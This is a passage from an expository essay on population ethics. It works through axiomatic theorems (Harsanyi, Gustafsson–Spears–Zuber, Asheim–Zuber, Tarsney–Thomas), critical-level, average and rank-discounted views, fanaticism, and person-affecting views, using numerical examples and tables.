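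The sum may also fail to measure total welfare, because a utility function built from Ann's choices between gambles may not measure how much she benefits. Hosoya contrasts this function with a kind of utility that Franz Alt studied in 1936, which measures the size of improvements. Suppose that Ann's gambling utility is the square root of her income, while the size of an improvement is the increase in income. Her gambling utility rises by one unit when her income goes from 0 to 1, from 1 to 4, or from 4 to 9. A society that adds up gambling utilities, and counts some gain to Bob as one unit, must value that gain the same as each of these improvements. But the improvements have sizes 1, 3 and 5, so Bob's gain cannot equal all three if society's ranking also comes from adding up the sizes of improvements.

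Hosoya proves that if both kinds of sum represent society's ranking, and people's situations can vary independently enough, the two kinds of utility must agree except for their zero and unit. Anyone who thinks they differ in other ways has to reject an assumption, and Hosoya rejects Pareto indifference. Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports the total view only if people's attitudes to risk reflect how much each outcome benefits them.

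### When it is uncertain who will exist

*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, 2023) proves a theorem that allows the population to vary. The theorem starts from lifetime welfare instead of constructing welfare from individual gambles, and it does not assume expected utility for individuals or for society. It relies mainly on two dominance principles, one comparing possible states of the world and the other comparing what individual people can expect.

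Their opening example is a fair coin toss. Ann exists only on heads, while Bob exists for certain.

| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| F | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Bob 7 |
| G | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Bob 1 |

F gives Bob an even chance of 1 or 7, and G gives him an even chance of 1 or 9. Whatever his attitude to risk, G is better for him as long as he prefers more welfare to less. Economists say that G stochastically dominates F for Bob. The choice doesn't affect Ann's welfare or whether she exists, so it is hard to deny that G is better. But the expected average is 4 under F and 3 under G, because under F Ann exists when Bob is badly off, and so lowers the average less. An agent that maximises expected average welfare therefore picks F, which is worse for Bob and no better for Ann.

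The theorem has six axioms:

- Completeness for Sure Prospects: the agent can rank any two populations when no risk is involved.
- Anonymity for Sure Outcomes: it makes no difference who has which level of welfare.
- Same-Population Continuity: tiny changes in the welfare of a fixed group don't cause jumps in the ranking.
- Minimal Critical Level: in at least one case, adding a person at some welfare level of zero or more leaves things exactly as good as before.
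- Social Statewise Dominance: if one prospect has an outcome at least as good in every state of the world, it is at least as good overall, and it is better if some outcome is better.
- Stochastic Dominance for Sure Individuals: suppose that two prospects contain the same people in each state, and that the choice leaves anyone who might not exist unaffected. If one reshuffling of the equally likely states makes everyone who is certain to exist at least as well off in one prospect as in the other, that prospect is at least as good, and it is better if someone is better off.

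The last axiom applies only when the reshuffling is the same for everyone. Turning Apart into Together would mean swapping heads and tails for Bob but not for Ann, so the axiom does not apply to Myerson's lotteries, and an egalitarian can accept it.

Together, the dominance axioms imply separability. Let $u$ and $v$ be two ways of sharing out welfare among the same people, and let $w$ be an extra group. Suppose the agent prefers $u$ when $w$ doesn't exist and $v$ when it does. It can choose between two tosses of a fair coin. The first gives $v$ alongside $w$ on heads and $u$ alone on tails. The second gives $u$ alongside $w$ on heads and $v$ alone on tails. The agent prefers the first toss's outcome in each state, so by Social Statewise Dominance it must prefer the first toss. But the people in $u$ and $v$ have the same chance of each welfare level under both tosses, and nothing changes for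 $w$, so Stochastic Dominance for Sure Individuals makes the tosses equally good. This is a contradiction, so the agent must rank $u$ and $v$ the same way whether or not $w$ exists.

Given separability and continuity, a sum represents the ranking of outcomes for a fixed population. The rest of the proof turns gambles into certainties by collecting everyone's welfare in one state. Let $c$ be a welfare level at which adding people never makes an outcome better or worse.

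| Step | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Ann $w_A$, Bob $w_B$ | Cara $w_C$, Dan $w_D$ |
| Add Cara and Dan at $c$ on heads | Ann $w_A$, Bob $w_B$, Cara $c$, Dan $c$ | Cara $w_C$, Dan $w_D$ |
| Swap heads and tails for Cara and Dan | Ann $w_A$, Bob $w_B$, Cara $w_C$, Dan $w_D$ | Cara $c$, Dan $c$ |

The addition is neutral by the choice of $c$. After it, Cara and Dan exist for certain, so the swap is neutral as well. Tails now contains only people at $c$, and the agent can judge the gamble by adding up everyone under heads. For $m$ equally likely states, the value of a prospect comes out as

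$$V = \sum_{s=1}^{m} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \in N(s)} \big[\varphi(w_{is}) - \varphi(c)\big]$$

where $N(s)$ is the set of people who exist in state $s$, $w_{is}$ is the welfare of person $i$ there, and $\varphi$ is an increasing function. Expected utility is a conclusion here, where Harsanyi had to assume it.

The axioms don't fix $\varphi$ or $c$. If $\varphi$ is linear and $c$ is zero, this is expected total welfare. If $\varphi$ is the square root, the agent gives priority to the worse off, so one person at 0 and another at 100 are only as good as two people at 25. The agent is then equally averse to risk, since one person with an even chance of 0 or 100 is as good as one person at 25 for certain. This answers Hosoya's complaint, because the agent can be more risk-averse than the people it acts for. But it can't be more averse to risk in a person's welfare than to inequality between people,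 because $\varphi$ determines both.

However, the six axioms do not quite imply the formula. An agent that takes total welfare, subtracts the square of the number of people, and maximises the expected result satisfies all six. It satisfies Stochastic Dominance for Sure Individuals because that axiom only compares prospects with the same people in each state, so the penalty for numbers cancels out. But the agent has no constant $c$, since it is indifferent to adding a second person at welfare 3, a third at 5 and a fourth at 7. The proof does not rule out such agents because it applies the argument about $u$, $v$ and $w$ to groups of different sizes, which Stochastic Dominance for Sure Individuals doesn't cover.

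One way to close the gap is to assume separability between populations of different sizes. Another is to use a stronger axiom that Gustafsson and colleagues discuss, under which two prospects are equally good whenever each possible person has the same chance of existing in both and, if they exist, the same chance of each welfare level. But this axiom also implies that Together and Apart are equally good, an assumption they had wanted to avoid. Even without closing the gap, the six axioms rule out expected average welfare, as Bob's case shows.

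### Joining populations together

Separability between populations of any size can also serve as the starting point. Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics*, imagine a planner comparing populations of the far future, none of whose members has been conceived yet. The planner sorts lives into positions. A position can be an income, a welfare level or an entire life story. A population is then just a list of how many people occupy each position, and the planner's ranking has to satisfy three axioms:

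- Weak order: the ranking is complete and transitive.
- Union: if $I$ is at least as good as $J$, it remains so when the same population $K$ joins both, and the reverse also holds.
- Archimedeanity: if $K$ is better than $L$, then for any $I$ and $J$, adding enough copies of $K$ to $I$ and equally many copies of $L$ to $J$ makes the first combination better.

A ranking satisfies all three if and only if each position $p$ has a number $u(p)$ such that the better population is the one with the greater sum $\sum_p I(p)\,u(p)$, where $I(p)$ is the number of people in position $p$.

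The proof is geometric. By Union, only the difference between two populations affects their ranking. Going from world A to world Z, for example, removes ten people at 100 and adds a thousand at 3. Combining two improvements gives another improvement, so once the proof extends the ranking to fractions of people, the improvements form a convex region and the worsenings form its mirror image. A flat surface through zero separates the two regions, and its coefficients are the numbers $u(p)$.

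Unlike von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, these numbers have a fixed zero, and only their unit is arbitrary. A position has utility zero when adding someone in that position makes the population neither better nor worse. Rusonik and Gilboa interpret zero-utility positions as those in which the planner believes people would be indifferent between existing and not existing. The axioms don't require that interpretation, and a planner could be reluctant to add people even if they would find their lives worth living.

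Archimedeanity deserves as much attention as Union. Suppose the planner makes the mild judgment that one life at 3 is better than no life. Let $K$ be that life, $L$ the empty population, $J$ world A, and $I$ a thousand people at −100. Archimedeanity then implies that adding enough lives at 3 to the thousand miserable people produces a population better than A, which is the very repugnant conclusion. Rusonik and Gilboa give a plainer example, in which someone's death becomes acceptable if enough other people earn $1,100 a month instead of $1,000. They regard the axiom as the key to where utilitarian reasoning applies, and they don't present their theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. Someone who thinks that no number of small benefits can outweigh a death will reject Archimedeanity but may still accept Union.

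Union can look wrong when people care how they compare with others. The planner can include this comparison in each person's position, so that earning 50,000 among equals differs from earning 50,000 among people who earn twice that. But Union then applies to impossible populations, such as two people who each earn half as much as the other.

### Critical levels and the sadistic conclusion

An additive agent still has to decide at what level a new life makes no difference. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, defend critical-level utilitarianism, which scores a population by how far each life exceeds a fixed critical level $\alpha$:

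$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w_i - \alpha)$$

The total view is the case where $\alpha$ is zero. The more general formula with $\varphi$ applies an increasing function to welfare before subtracting. Blackorby and colleagues report that this general version is the only kind of ranking that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity, separability across populations of any size and the existence of at least one critical level. To also avoid the repugnant conclusion as they define it, the ranking must have a positive critical level.

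A population can't have two critical levels. If adding Cara at 3 and adding her at 4 both left things exactly as good as before, then Cara at 3 would be exactly as good as Cara at 4, although she is better off at 4 and nobody else is affected. Kuruc and colleagues credit Broome with showing that this rules out the common intuition that a new life makes no difference anywhere within some range of welfare levels. (A view that leaves populations unranked can keep such a range in another form.)

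With a positive critical level, a life worth living can count against a history. Blackorby and colleagues defend this by arguing that nobody gains by coming into existence, because people who never exist have no interests. Existing people do have interests, and a positive critical level doesn't make it better to kill those who fall below it. Suppose the critical level is 2 and two people have lifetime welfare of 4 and 1, so their total score is (4 − 2) + (1 − 2) = 1. If killing the worse-off person would lower her lifetime welfare to 0, the score would fall to 0, so it is better to let her live. If she had never existed, the score would have been 2, so it would have been better not to create her.

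With a critical level of 5, the three worlds change places.

| World | Who lives, and how well | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 950 |
| A+ | 10 people at 101, and 990 at 1 | −3,000 |
| Z | 1,000 people at 3 | −2,000 |

A now ranks first. But A+ and Z both rank below an empty world, which scores 0, even though every life in them is worth living.

This leads to the sadistic conclusion. Adding 100 people at 1 changes the score by 100 × (1 − 5) = −400, while adding one person at −100 changes it by −105. An agent that has to do one or the other therefore creates the person in torment rather than the hundred people who would be glad to be alive. It makes the same choice whenever the alternative is 27 or more people at 1.

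A smaller positive critical level does not avoid the sadistic conclusion. Each added life with welfare between zero and the critical level lowers the score a little, and enough of them lower it more than any given amount of misery does. A critical level of zero avoids the sadistic conclusion but ranks Z above A. With a negative critical level, adding some miserable lives counts as an improvement. So an additive agent can't avoid all of these conclusions by moving the critical level.

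Defenders of a positive critical level can say that lives at 1 are barely worth living, so the agent loses little by preventing them. That helps with one such life, but the comparison with torment adds up many small losses. The critical-level view was supposed to stop large numbers of barely good lives from outweighing everything else, but here they still determine the ranking, by counting against an outcome instead of for it.

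### Tiny probabilities and enormous populations

Large numbers cause further trouble when combined with small probabilities, although expected utility often handles long odds sensibly. *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares a charity that certainly saves one life with one that has a 1% chance of saving a thousand. The second will probably save nobody, but it saves ten lives in expectation, and choosing it is at least reasonable.

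Now offer an agent that maximises expected total welfare a choice between world A for certain and a gamble. With probability $p$ the gamble produces $10^{12}$ people at 3, and otherwise nobody ever lives. A has a total of 1,000, so the agent takes the gamble when

$$p \times 3 \times 10^{12} > 1{,}000$$

which means whenever $p$ exceeds about 3.3 in ten billion. It gives up ten excellent lives for an almost certain void. With a larger prize, the probability could be smaller still. A critical level of 5 rules out this particular prize, but $10^{12}$ people at 6 would beat A at any probability above 9.5 in ten billion. Putting a ceiling on how much one life can count doesn't help either, because the number of lives has no ceiling.

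Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* calls the willingness to make such trades fanaticism and argues for a more moderate decision theory. Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* shows that moderation has problems too. Suppose an agent has A for certain and is offered a series of trades, each of which cuts the chance of success by 1% but makes the prize vastly larger. After about 2,170 trades, the chance of success is below 3.3 in ten billion. If every trade is an improvement, transitivity implies that the final gamble is better than A. The agent must therefore be reckless and accept the final gamble, be timid and refuse some slight increase in risk however large the gain, or give up transitivity.

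An agent can be moderate by treating probabilities below some threshold as zero. But it is then indifferent between two gambles that differ only in whether a trillion people flourish or suffer in one very unlikely state, which violates Social Statewise Dominance.

### Why bounding utility makes other people matter

Another way is to keep the total as the ranking of histories but to maximise the expectation of a bounded function of it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow this. For totals $S$ of zero or more, let utility be

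$$F(S) = \frac{S}{S + 1{,}000}$$

which never reaches 1. World A has utility 0.5, so no prize, however large, can justify giving it up for a gamble with less than an even chance of success.

This agent is timid. If it already had $10^{12}$ people with welfare of 3 for certain, it would refuse any increase in their number or welfare, however large, that carried a risk above about 3.3 in ten billion of nobody living. Its choices also depend on people whom those choices don't affect. Suppose it can either create A's ten people for certain or take a 40% chance of creating Z's thousand people and otherwise create nobody. Far away, a hundred other people, each with welfare of 100, may or may not exist.

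| Other people | Utility of ten people at 100 for certain | Expected utility of the 40% chance | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.300 | ten people for certain |
| 100 people at 100 | 0.91667 | 0.91688 | the gamble |

An agent that maximises the expected total takes the gamble in both cases, since 40% of 3,000 is more than 1,000. The bounded agent needs to find out about the hundred strangers before it can decide, even if they lived and died long ago. The bound also gives less protection as the number of strangers grows. If their welfare adds up to a trillion, the bounded agent will give up A's ten people for the gamble on $10^{12}$ people at 3 once the probability exceeds about 1.3 in a billion.

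A better choice of $F$ cannot remove this dependence. Suppose Ann will exist, with welfare $x$, only if a coin lands heads. Bob will exist for certain, and the agent can give him $a$ on heads and $b$ on tails, or the other way round. His chances are the same either way and nothing changes for Ann, so an agent whose choice doesn't depend on her must be indifferent:

$$F(x+a) + F(b) = F(x+b) + F(a)$$

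Rearranging gives $F(x+a) - F(a) = F(x+b) - F(b)$, so adding $x$ must raise utility by the same amount whatever the total was before. An increasing function with that property is a straight line, which has no bound. Some curved functions, such as $1 - e^{-S/1000}$, make an agent ignore strangers who are certain to exist, but strangers who exist only if the coin lands heads still affect its choices.

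The dependence can also make the agent's choices worse for some people without helping anyone. Suppose the hundred strangers exist only on heads and the ten people exist for certain. The agent can give each of the ten 100 on heads and 0 on tails, or 0 on heads and 1 on tails. The first option has an expected utility of about 0.458 and the second about 0.459. So the bounded agent gives each of the ten an even chance of 1 instead of an even chance of 100.

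## Non-additive views: average, variable-value and rank-discounted welfare

Bounding utility changes which gambles an agent accepts but still ranks Z above A. A positive critical level ranks A above Z but implies the sadistic conclusion. An agent can also drop the assumption that each life adds a fixed amount, and let a life's contribution depend on how many other people there are or how well off they are.

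One reason to do so is that a plain sum gives the billionth life as much weight as the first. The philosopher Thomas Hurka suggested in 1983 that extra lives should count for less as a population grows. Another reason is concern for the worst-off. In *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, Asheim and Zuber (2018) imagine that all generations are equally well off and the present one could make a sacrifice that gives every later generation the same small benefit. An agent that adds up welfare demands the sacrifice if there are enough later generations, while one that gives the worst-off absolute priority never does. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden call these two extremes the tyranny of aggregation and the tyranny of non-aggregation.

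### Three formulas

Let $\bar w$ be the average welfare of $n$ people, and let $w_{[r]}$ be the welfare of the $r$-th worst-off person, so that $w_{[1]}$ belongs to the worst-off of all. Three ways of scoring a history are

$$V_{\text{average}} = \bar w$$

$$V_{\text{dampened}} = \bar w\,(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^{n-1})$$

$$V_{\text{rank}} = w_{[1]} + 0.9\,w_{[2]} + 0.9^2\,w_{[3]} + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}\,w_{[n]}$$

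The dampened formula, a variable-value view, multiplies average welfare by a number that grows with the population but never reaches 100. It ranks small populations much as the total view does, and large ones much as the average view does. The rank-discounted formula gives the worst-off person full weight and each better-off person 10% less than the one before.

| World | Who lives, and how well | Average | Dampened | Rank-discounted |
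|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 100 | 956 | 651 |
| A+ | the same 10 at 101, and 990 more at 1 | 2 | 200 | 10 |
| Z | 1,000 people at 3 | 3 | 300 | 30 |

All three formulas rank the worlds in the order A, Z, A+. In A+, the rank-discounted formula gives the ten people at 101 practically no weight, because 990 people come before them. The dampened and rank-discounted formulas agree when they use the same factor and everyone is equally well off, as they are in A and Z. With a factor of 0.99 in both, the dampened formula would give A+ a score of 200 and the rank-discounted formula would give it about 100, because only rank-discounting penalises inequality.

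Both formulas avoid the repugnant conclusion because they limit how much value extra lives at one level can add. With a factor of 0.9, no population at level 3 can score more than 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. But avoiding the conclusion doesn't guarantee that A beats Z. With a factor of 0.999, A scores about 996 and Z about 1,897. The limit for lives at level 3 is then 3,000, and exceeding it takes 31 people at 100, not just the ten in A. The formulas still avoid the conclusion, since that requires only that some population of excellent lives beat every population at level 3.

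The discounting has to start from the worst-off. In 1991 Theodore Sider described a principle he called GV, which starts from the best-off instead when lives are worth living. With a factor of 0.9, it gives A 651, A+ about 661 and Z 30. This satisfies Dominance Addition, since A+ now beats A. But, as Asheim and Zuber point out, taking welfare from a poor person and giving it to a rich one then counts as an improvement.

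### The axioms behind rank-discounting

The general version has a critical level and a function that rescales welfare. It comes from Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, who call it rank-discounted critical-level generalized utilitarianism. Up to a constant multiple, its score is

$$V = \sum_{r=1}^{n} \beta^{\,r-1}\big[u(w_{[r]}) - u(c)\big]$$

where $\beta$ is a factor between 0 and 1, $u$ is a continuous increasing function and $c$ is a welfare level of zero or more. They prove that a ranking has this form exactly when it satisfies seven axioms:

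- Order: the ranking is complete and transitive.
- Continuity: while the number of people stays fixed, tiny changes in welfare don't cause jumps in the ranking.
- Suppes–Sen: line up two populations of the same size from worst-off to best-off. If the first has at least as much welfare at every position, and more at some position, it is better.
- Existence independence of the best-off: adding the same person to two populations of equal size doesn't change how they rank, provided that she is at least as well off as everyone in both.
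- Existence independence of the worst-off: adding the same person to any two populations doesn't change how they rank, provided that nobody in either is worse off than she is.
- Existence of a critical level: for some population size, adding a person at $c$ makes no difference when nobody else is above $c$.
- Existence of egalitarian equivalence: if X is better than Y, there is a welfare level at which arbitrarily large populations, with everyone at that level, rank between X and Y.

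Full separability would let the agent ignore any unaffected person. The two independence axioms let the agent ignore unaffected people only at the extremes. The ranking can therefore avoid the weak repugnant conclusion, which Sakamoto showed follows from full separability.

The same two axioms also produce the discounting. Together with the first three, they imply that a sum with one term per position represents the ranking for each population size. Adding someone worse off than everybody else moves the others up one position. This must not change how the original populations rank, so moving up one position can only multiply every term by a common factor, $\beta$. The egalitarian-equivalence axiom then implies that $\beta$ is below 1. If $\beta$ were 1 or more, adding enough people at some level just below $c$ would make a population worse than any given alternative, so large equal populations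 could not stay between X and Y.

The parameter $c$ is the critical level only when nobody's welfare is above $c$. Suppose that $c$ is zero, $u$ is welfare itself and the discount factor is 0.9. A person added to world A with welfare below 100 takes the first position and reduces the weight of each of the ten existing people by 10%, which lowers A's total of 651 by about 65. Adding her therefore improves the history only if her welfare exceeds about 65. In Z the corresponding level is about 3.

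As $\beta$ approaches 1, the formula approaches the critical-level view, with welfare rescaled by $u$. As $\beta$ approaches 0, it approaches critical-level leximin, which first compares the worst-off people in the two populations, moves on to the next worst-off only if they tie, and compares any people left over with $c$. Asheim and Zuber reject leximin because it ranks one person at 101 above any number of people at 100.

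A fixed factor can also produce leximin's verdicts if the populations are large enough. With a factor of 0.9, one person at 1 and another at 100 score 91 together, while two people at 2 score 3.8. If each person is replaced by $k$ people at the same level, the proportions stay the same, but the unequal population ranks higher only up to $k = 43$. From $k = 44$ on, the equal population ranks higher.

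Asheim and Zuber (2018) argue that this apparent defect is necessary to avoid both tyrannies. They require that some sufficiently small loss to one person be tolerable when everyone else gains enough, and that some gain to a very badly-off person justify small losses to any number of very well-off people. A ranking that satisfies their basic axioms can meet both requirements only if copying a population can change the ranking. In the generations case, a factor of 0.9 gives a middle answer. The generation that makes the sacrifice becomes the worst-off and has weight 1, while all later generations together have a weight below 9 (treating each generation as one person). The sacrifice is worthwhile if it is less than nine times the benefit to each later generation and there are enough later generations.

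Asheim and Zuber (2014) also consider how many people should share a fixed stock of goods. Suppose the stock could give 1,000 people the minimum share, at which welfare is zero, and each life contributes one minus the ratio of the minimum share to the person's own share. An agent that adds up these contributions chooses 500 people, each with twice the minimum. An agent that discounts them by rank, with a factor of 0.99, chooses about 217 people, each with 4.6 times the minimum. An agent that ranks by the average gives the whole stock to one person.

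The simplest version of the formula, with $c$ at zero and welfare untransformed, keeps some of its appeal. Helping anyone always raises the score. As on the critical-level view, it can be bad to create someone whom it would also be bad to kill. Suppose Ann is the only person and would live at 1,000. With a factor of 0.99, creating Bob at 1 lowers the score from 1,000 to 991, but killing him once he exists does not restore the lost points.

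This difference between not creating and killing may be too small. Suppose Ann would have a lifetime welfare of 100, but the agent could instead end her life when her welfare total has reached 50 and create Bob, who would have a lifetime welfare of 50. The total view ranks these outcomes equally. Rank-discounting at 0.9 gives the replacement a score of 50 + 45 = 95, so it is worse than letting Ann live. But if Bob's lifetime welfare would be 56, the score rises to 100.4 and killing Ann becomes an improvement. If an agent should refuse such trades, it needs a further rule about killing.

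### What these views give up

All three formulas violate Dominance Addition, since each ranks A+ far below A. Someone who already objects to the inequality in A+ loses little by giving up that condition.

Arrhenius's five-condition theorem of 2011 doesn't use Dominance Addition, so each view must also violate at least one of that theorem's conditions. The average and dampened views violate Weak Non-Sadism. Rank-discounting satisfies it if $u$ has an upper bound, as Asheim and Zuber show, but violates General Non-Extreme Priority. Suppose one person is at welfare level 1, a hundred are at 2, and any number are at 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, those at 3 have a combined weight of at most 0.00024. Raising them all to 100 therefore adds less than 0.024 to the score, which cannot make up for a loss of 0.1 to the person at the bottom. The formula was meant to avoid the tyranny of non-aggregation,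 and Asheim and Zuber acknowledge that it fails to do so here because people in the middle use up almost all the weight.

The average view can even count adding a bad life as an improvement in itself. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, describe two people at 6 and −14, whose average is −4. Adding a third person at −2 raises the average to about −3.3, although she would have been better off with a life of no experiences at all. They show that every number-dampened view except the total view has this problem in some cases. With the dampened formula above, adding a life at −2 to a thousand people at −4 raises the score from about −400.0 to −399.8. To fix this, Hurka suggested using the plain total whenever the average is negative.

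Under rank-discounting, adding a bad life is never an improvement in itself, but under all three views it can be better than adding good lives. Adding one life at −100 to world A is better than adding three lives at 1 under the average and rank-discounted formulas, and better than adding 29 lives at 1 under the dampened formula. Some people deny that this is sadistic, because the agent is choosing the smaller of two losses. That reply works only if adding people who are glad to be alive is a loss, which is the point in dispute.

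### Conflicts with what each person can expect

Asheim and Zuber give axioms for ranking histories, and say that practical use also needs an explicit treatment of risk. The obvious extension is to maximise the expected score, but this can lead the agent to reject a gamble that would raise everyone's expected welfare.

Suppose that a fair coin toss gives 4 to either Ann or Bob and 0 to the other, and that the alternative gives both of them 1.9 for certain. With a rank-discount factor of 0.5, either result of the toss scores 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, while the alternative scores 1.9 + 0.5 × 1.9 = 2.85. The agent therefore refuses the toss, which lowers each person's expected welfare from 2 to 1.9.

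A defender can answer that a cautious person may also prefer a certain 1.9 to the toss. Some additive views also rank the alternative higher. An agent that adds up the square roots of welfare, for example, values the toss at 2 and the alternative at about 2.76. So this case is an objection to any view that gives enough weight to inequality in the result, not only to rank-discounting.

The earlier choice between prospects F and G is harder to excuse. Ann exists only on heads, with welfare 1. Bob gets 1 on heads and 7 on tails under F, and 9 on heads and 1 on tails under G, so G is better for Bob and no different for Ann. With a discount factor of 0.5, F scores 1.5 on heads and 7 on tails, for an expected score of 4.25. G scores 5.5 and 1, for an expected score of 3.25. The rank-discounting agent therefore chooses F, as does an agent that maximises expected average welfare. The weight on Bob's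 welfare halves when Ann exists below him, so the rank-discounting agent prefers him to be well off when she doesn't exist.

The agent could instead work out each person's expected welfare first and then apply the discounting. In the case of the toss, both people expect 2, so the toss scores 2 + 1 = 3 and beats the alternative's 2.85. But the agent then prefers the toss to the certain 1.9 for both, even though it ranks each of the toss's possible results below that outcome. As soon as the coin lands, it will wish it had chosen otherwise, whichever side comes up. This violates Social Statewise Dominance, which even most egalitarians accept. (The method also needs a rule for people who may never exist, since absence is not a welfare level.)

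### When most people are unaffected

All three formulas let the choice between two histories depend on people whose lives are the same in both, including the dead. Blackorby and colleagues imagine colonists who leave Earth in a spaceship and permanently lose contact with the planet. If the colonists rank by averages, they can't tell which of their own options is better without knowing how people on Earth are doing.

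In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove that, for many non-additive views, an agent who holds the view chooses as if it held an additive one when the unaffected population is large enough.

For the average view the derivation takes a few lines. Suppose $N$ unaffected people have an average welfare of $c$, and the agent's choice adds a population $X$ of $n_X$ people with total welfare $T_X$. The average over everyone is

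$$\frac{cN + T_X}{N + n_X} = c + \frac{T_X - c\,n_X}{N + n_X}$$

The numerator on the right, $T_X - c\,n_X$, is the score of $X$ on the critical-level view with critical level $c$. Call it $K_X$. Adding $Y$ instead would give $c + K_Y/(N + n_Y)$. When $N$ is much larger than both populations, the two denominators are almost equal, so the agent prefers whichever population has the higher critical-level score. Multiplying out gives the exact size needed. If $K_X$ is greater than $K_Y$, the average view also prefers $X$ once

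$$N > \frac{n_X K_Y - n_Y K_X}{K_X - K_Y}$$

Take $c$ to be zero, so that the critical-level scores are just totals, and let the agent add either the people of Z or the people of A. The formula gives

$$N > \frac{1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 - 10 \times 3{,}000}{3{,}000 - 1{,}000} = 485$$

If more than 485 unaffected people have an average welfare of zero, an agent that ranks by averages prefers adding Z to adding A. If there are more than 980, it ranks Z above A+ and A+ above A, as the total view does.

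This undermines a main reason for adopting the average view. The view avoids the repugnant conclusion when no one else exists, but if there are enough unaffected people at zero, adding a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than adding any given population of excellent ones. Tarsney and Thomas call this Repugnant Addition. If the unaffected people have a positive average, the view has the opposite problem. For example, if their average is 5 and there are more than about 1,084 of them, adding ten people at −100 is better than adding a thousand people at 3. An additive view has only one of these problems, depending on its critical level, whereas the average view has both, and which one arises depends on the average welfare of the unaffected people.

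Variable-value views converge in the same way, because once their multiplier levels off, only the average matters. No general formula gives the number of unaffected people this takes, since a variable-value view can match the total view up to any population size before its multiplier levels off. Tarsney and Thomas also consider egalitarian views that subtract a penalty for inequality from the total or the average. With a large unaffected population, these converge to additive views that give priority to the worse off.

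Rank-discounting with a constant factor instead converges to critical-level leximin, with the critical level at the highest welfare found among the unaffected people. Suppose that a hundred people live at 100 and the factor is 0.9. Adding one person at 99.9 lowers the score by about 0.097, because she ranks first and everyone else's welfare then gets less weight. Adding any number of people at 200 as well cannot make up for this, because they rank last and together contribute less than 0.048. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and find it crazy. It is hard to defend by appeal to equality or average welfare, because a life at 99.9 hardly affects either.

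A rank-discounting agent can avoid snobbery by letting the weights fall towards a positive floor instead of towards zero. Its ranking then converges to the total view, at least when the people it can add are no worse off than the worst-off of the others. But Asheim and Zuber (2018) prove that when the weights don't have a finite sum, as with a positive floor, the ranking leads to the repugnant conclusion if $c$ is zero and to the very sadistic conclusion if $c$ is positive. (The very sadistic conclusion is that for any population of terrible lives, there is a worse one in which every life is worth living.) Weights that fall to zero avoid these conclusions in isolated populations but lead to snobbery in large ones.

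The unaffected population is probably large in practice. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least $10^{11}$ wild mammals have been alive at any time in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, and that a tenth of them die each year. That makes about $6.6 \times 10^{17}$ past mammals, compared with fewer than $10^{10}$ people alive today. Weighting the animals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, so that a mouse counts for less than a human, reduces the figure to about $10^{13}$, which is still a thousand times the present human population.

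Numbers of this size change how much weight the average view gives to humanity's survival. Tarsney and Thomas take $10^{10}$ present people at 1, a possible future population of $10^{17}$ people at 2, and an even chance of a catastrophe that would prevent those future people from existing. They ask how much welfare the present generation should give up for a slight reduction in that risk. If no one else exists, an agent that maximises expected average welfare would give up about 0.02 points per person for each percentage point of reduction. It would give up about 2,000 times as much if there were also $10^{13}$ unaffected beings at an average of zero, and about ten million times as much if there were $10^{20}$. The critical-level view also implies this last figure.

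But the average of zero is a guess. Most wild animals die young, and Tarsney and Thomas think it plausible that their average welfare is slightly negative, at least if welfare consists of pleasure and pain. On the average view, the critical level for new lives would then be slightly below zero, so an agent would have a reason to create people whose lives are not quite worth living. If flourishing civilisations elsewhere in the universe outnumber the animals, the critical level could instead be so high that most human lives fall below it.

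## Views on which the ranking depends on who exists and what else could be chosen

The total, the average and the rank-discounted sum all ignore who the people are. Replacing Ann with an equally well-off stranger changes none of the scores. Many people think this misses why welfare matters, which is that it matters to someone. On person-affecting views, an act is better or worse because of what it does to particular people, and a person who is never created cannot lose anything.

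Jan Narveson summed up the idea in a slogan in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, develops a version on which the reasons for an act depend wholly on what particular individuals could say for or against it from their own points of view. Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, states the second half of the slogan as the principle that, other things being equal, an agent may create people who would have good lives but doesn't have to. Many who accept this also hold that an agent must not create people who would have bad lives, and the two claims are together called the procreation asymmetry.

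The principle is attractive because an agent that declines to create a happy person leaves no victim. It seems less attractive when one considers the love, knowledge and achievement that the missing life would have contained. Thornley, who rejects person-affecting views, thinks these intuitions cancel out and that arguments have to settle the matter.

### Whose welfare counts

As Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, defines them, person-affecting views make the moral weight of someone's welfare depend on when she lives or on whether her existence is actual, merely possible or certain. Three versions draw the line in different places:

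- Presentism counts the people who are alive when the agent chooses.
- Actualism counts everyone who ever actually lives, given what the agent in fact does.
- Necessitarianism counts the people who live whatever the agent chooses.

Suppose Dora will be born next year whatever happens, and Eve will be born only if the agent creates her. Under presentism, neither woman counts. Under necessitarianism, Dora counts but Eve does not. Under actualism, Dora counts, and so does Eve if the agent creates her.

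Presentism therefore implies that there is nothing wrong with burying waste that will poison Dora, provided that it harms nobody alive today. Under necessitarianism, the harm to Dora counts against burying it. But almost any large policy changes who is conceived, so few of the people born a century from now would exist under every option, and the two views nearly coincide for long-term policy. Under both views, the fact that Eve's life would be agony doesn't count against creating her. It does under actualism, because Eve is an actual person if the agent creates her, and this helps actualists explain the procreation asymmetry.

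Harm-based views count everyone who lives in an outcome, but only for how far their life falls short of the best life they could have had among the available options. These views do not count never existing as a harm.

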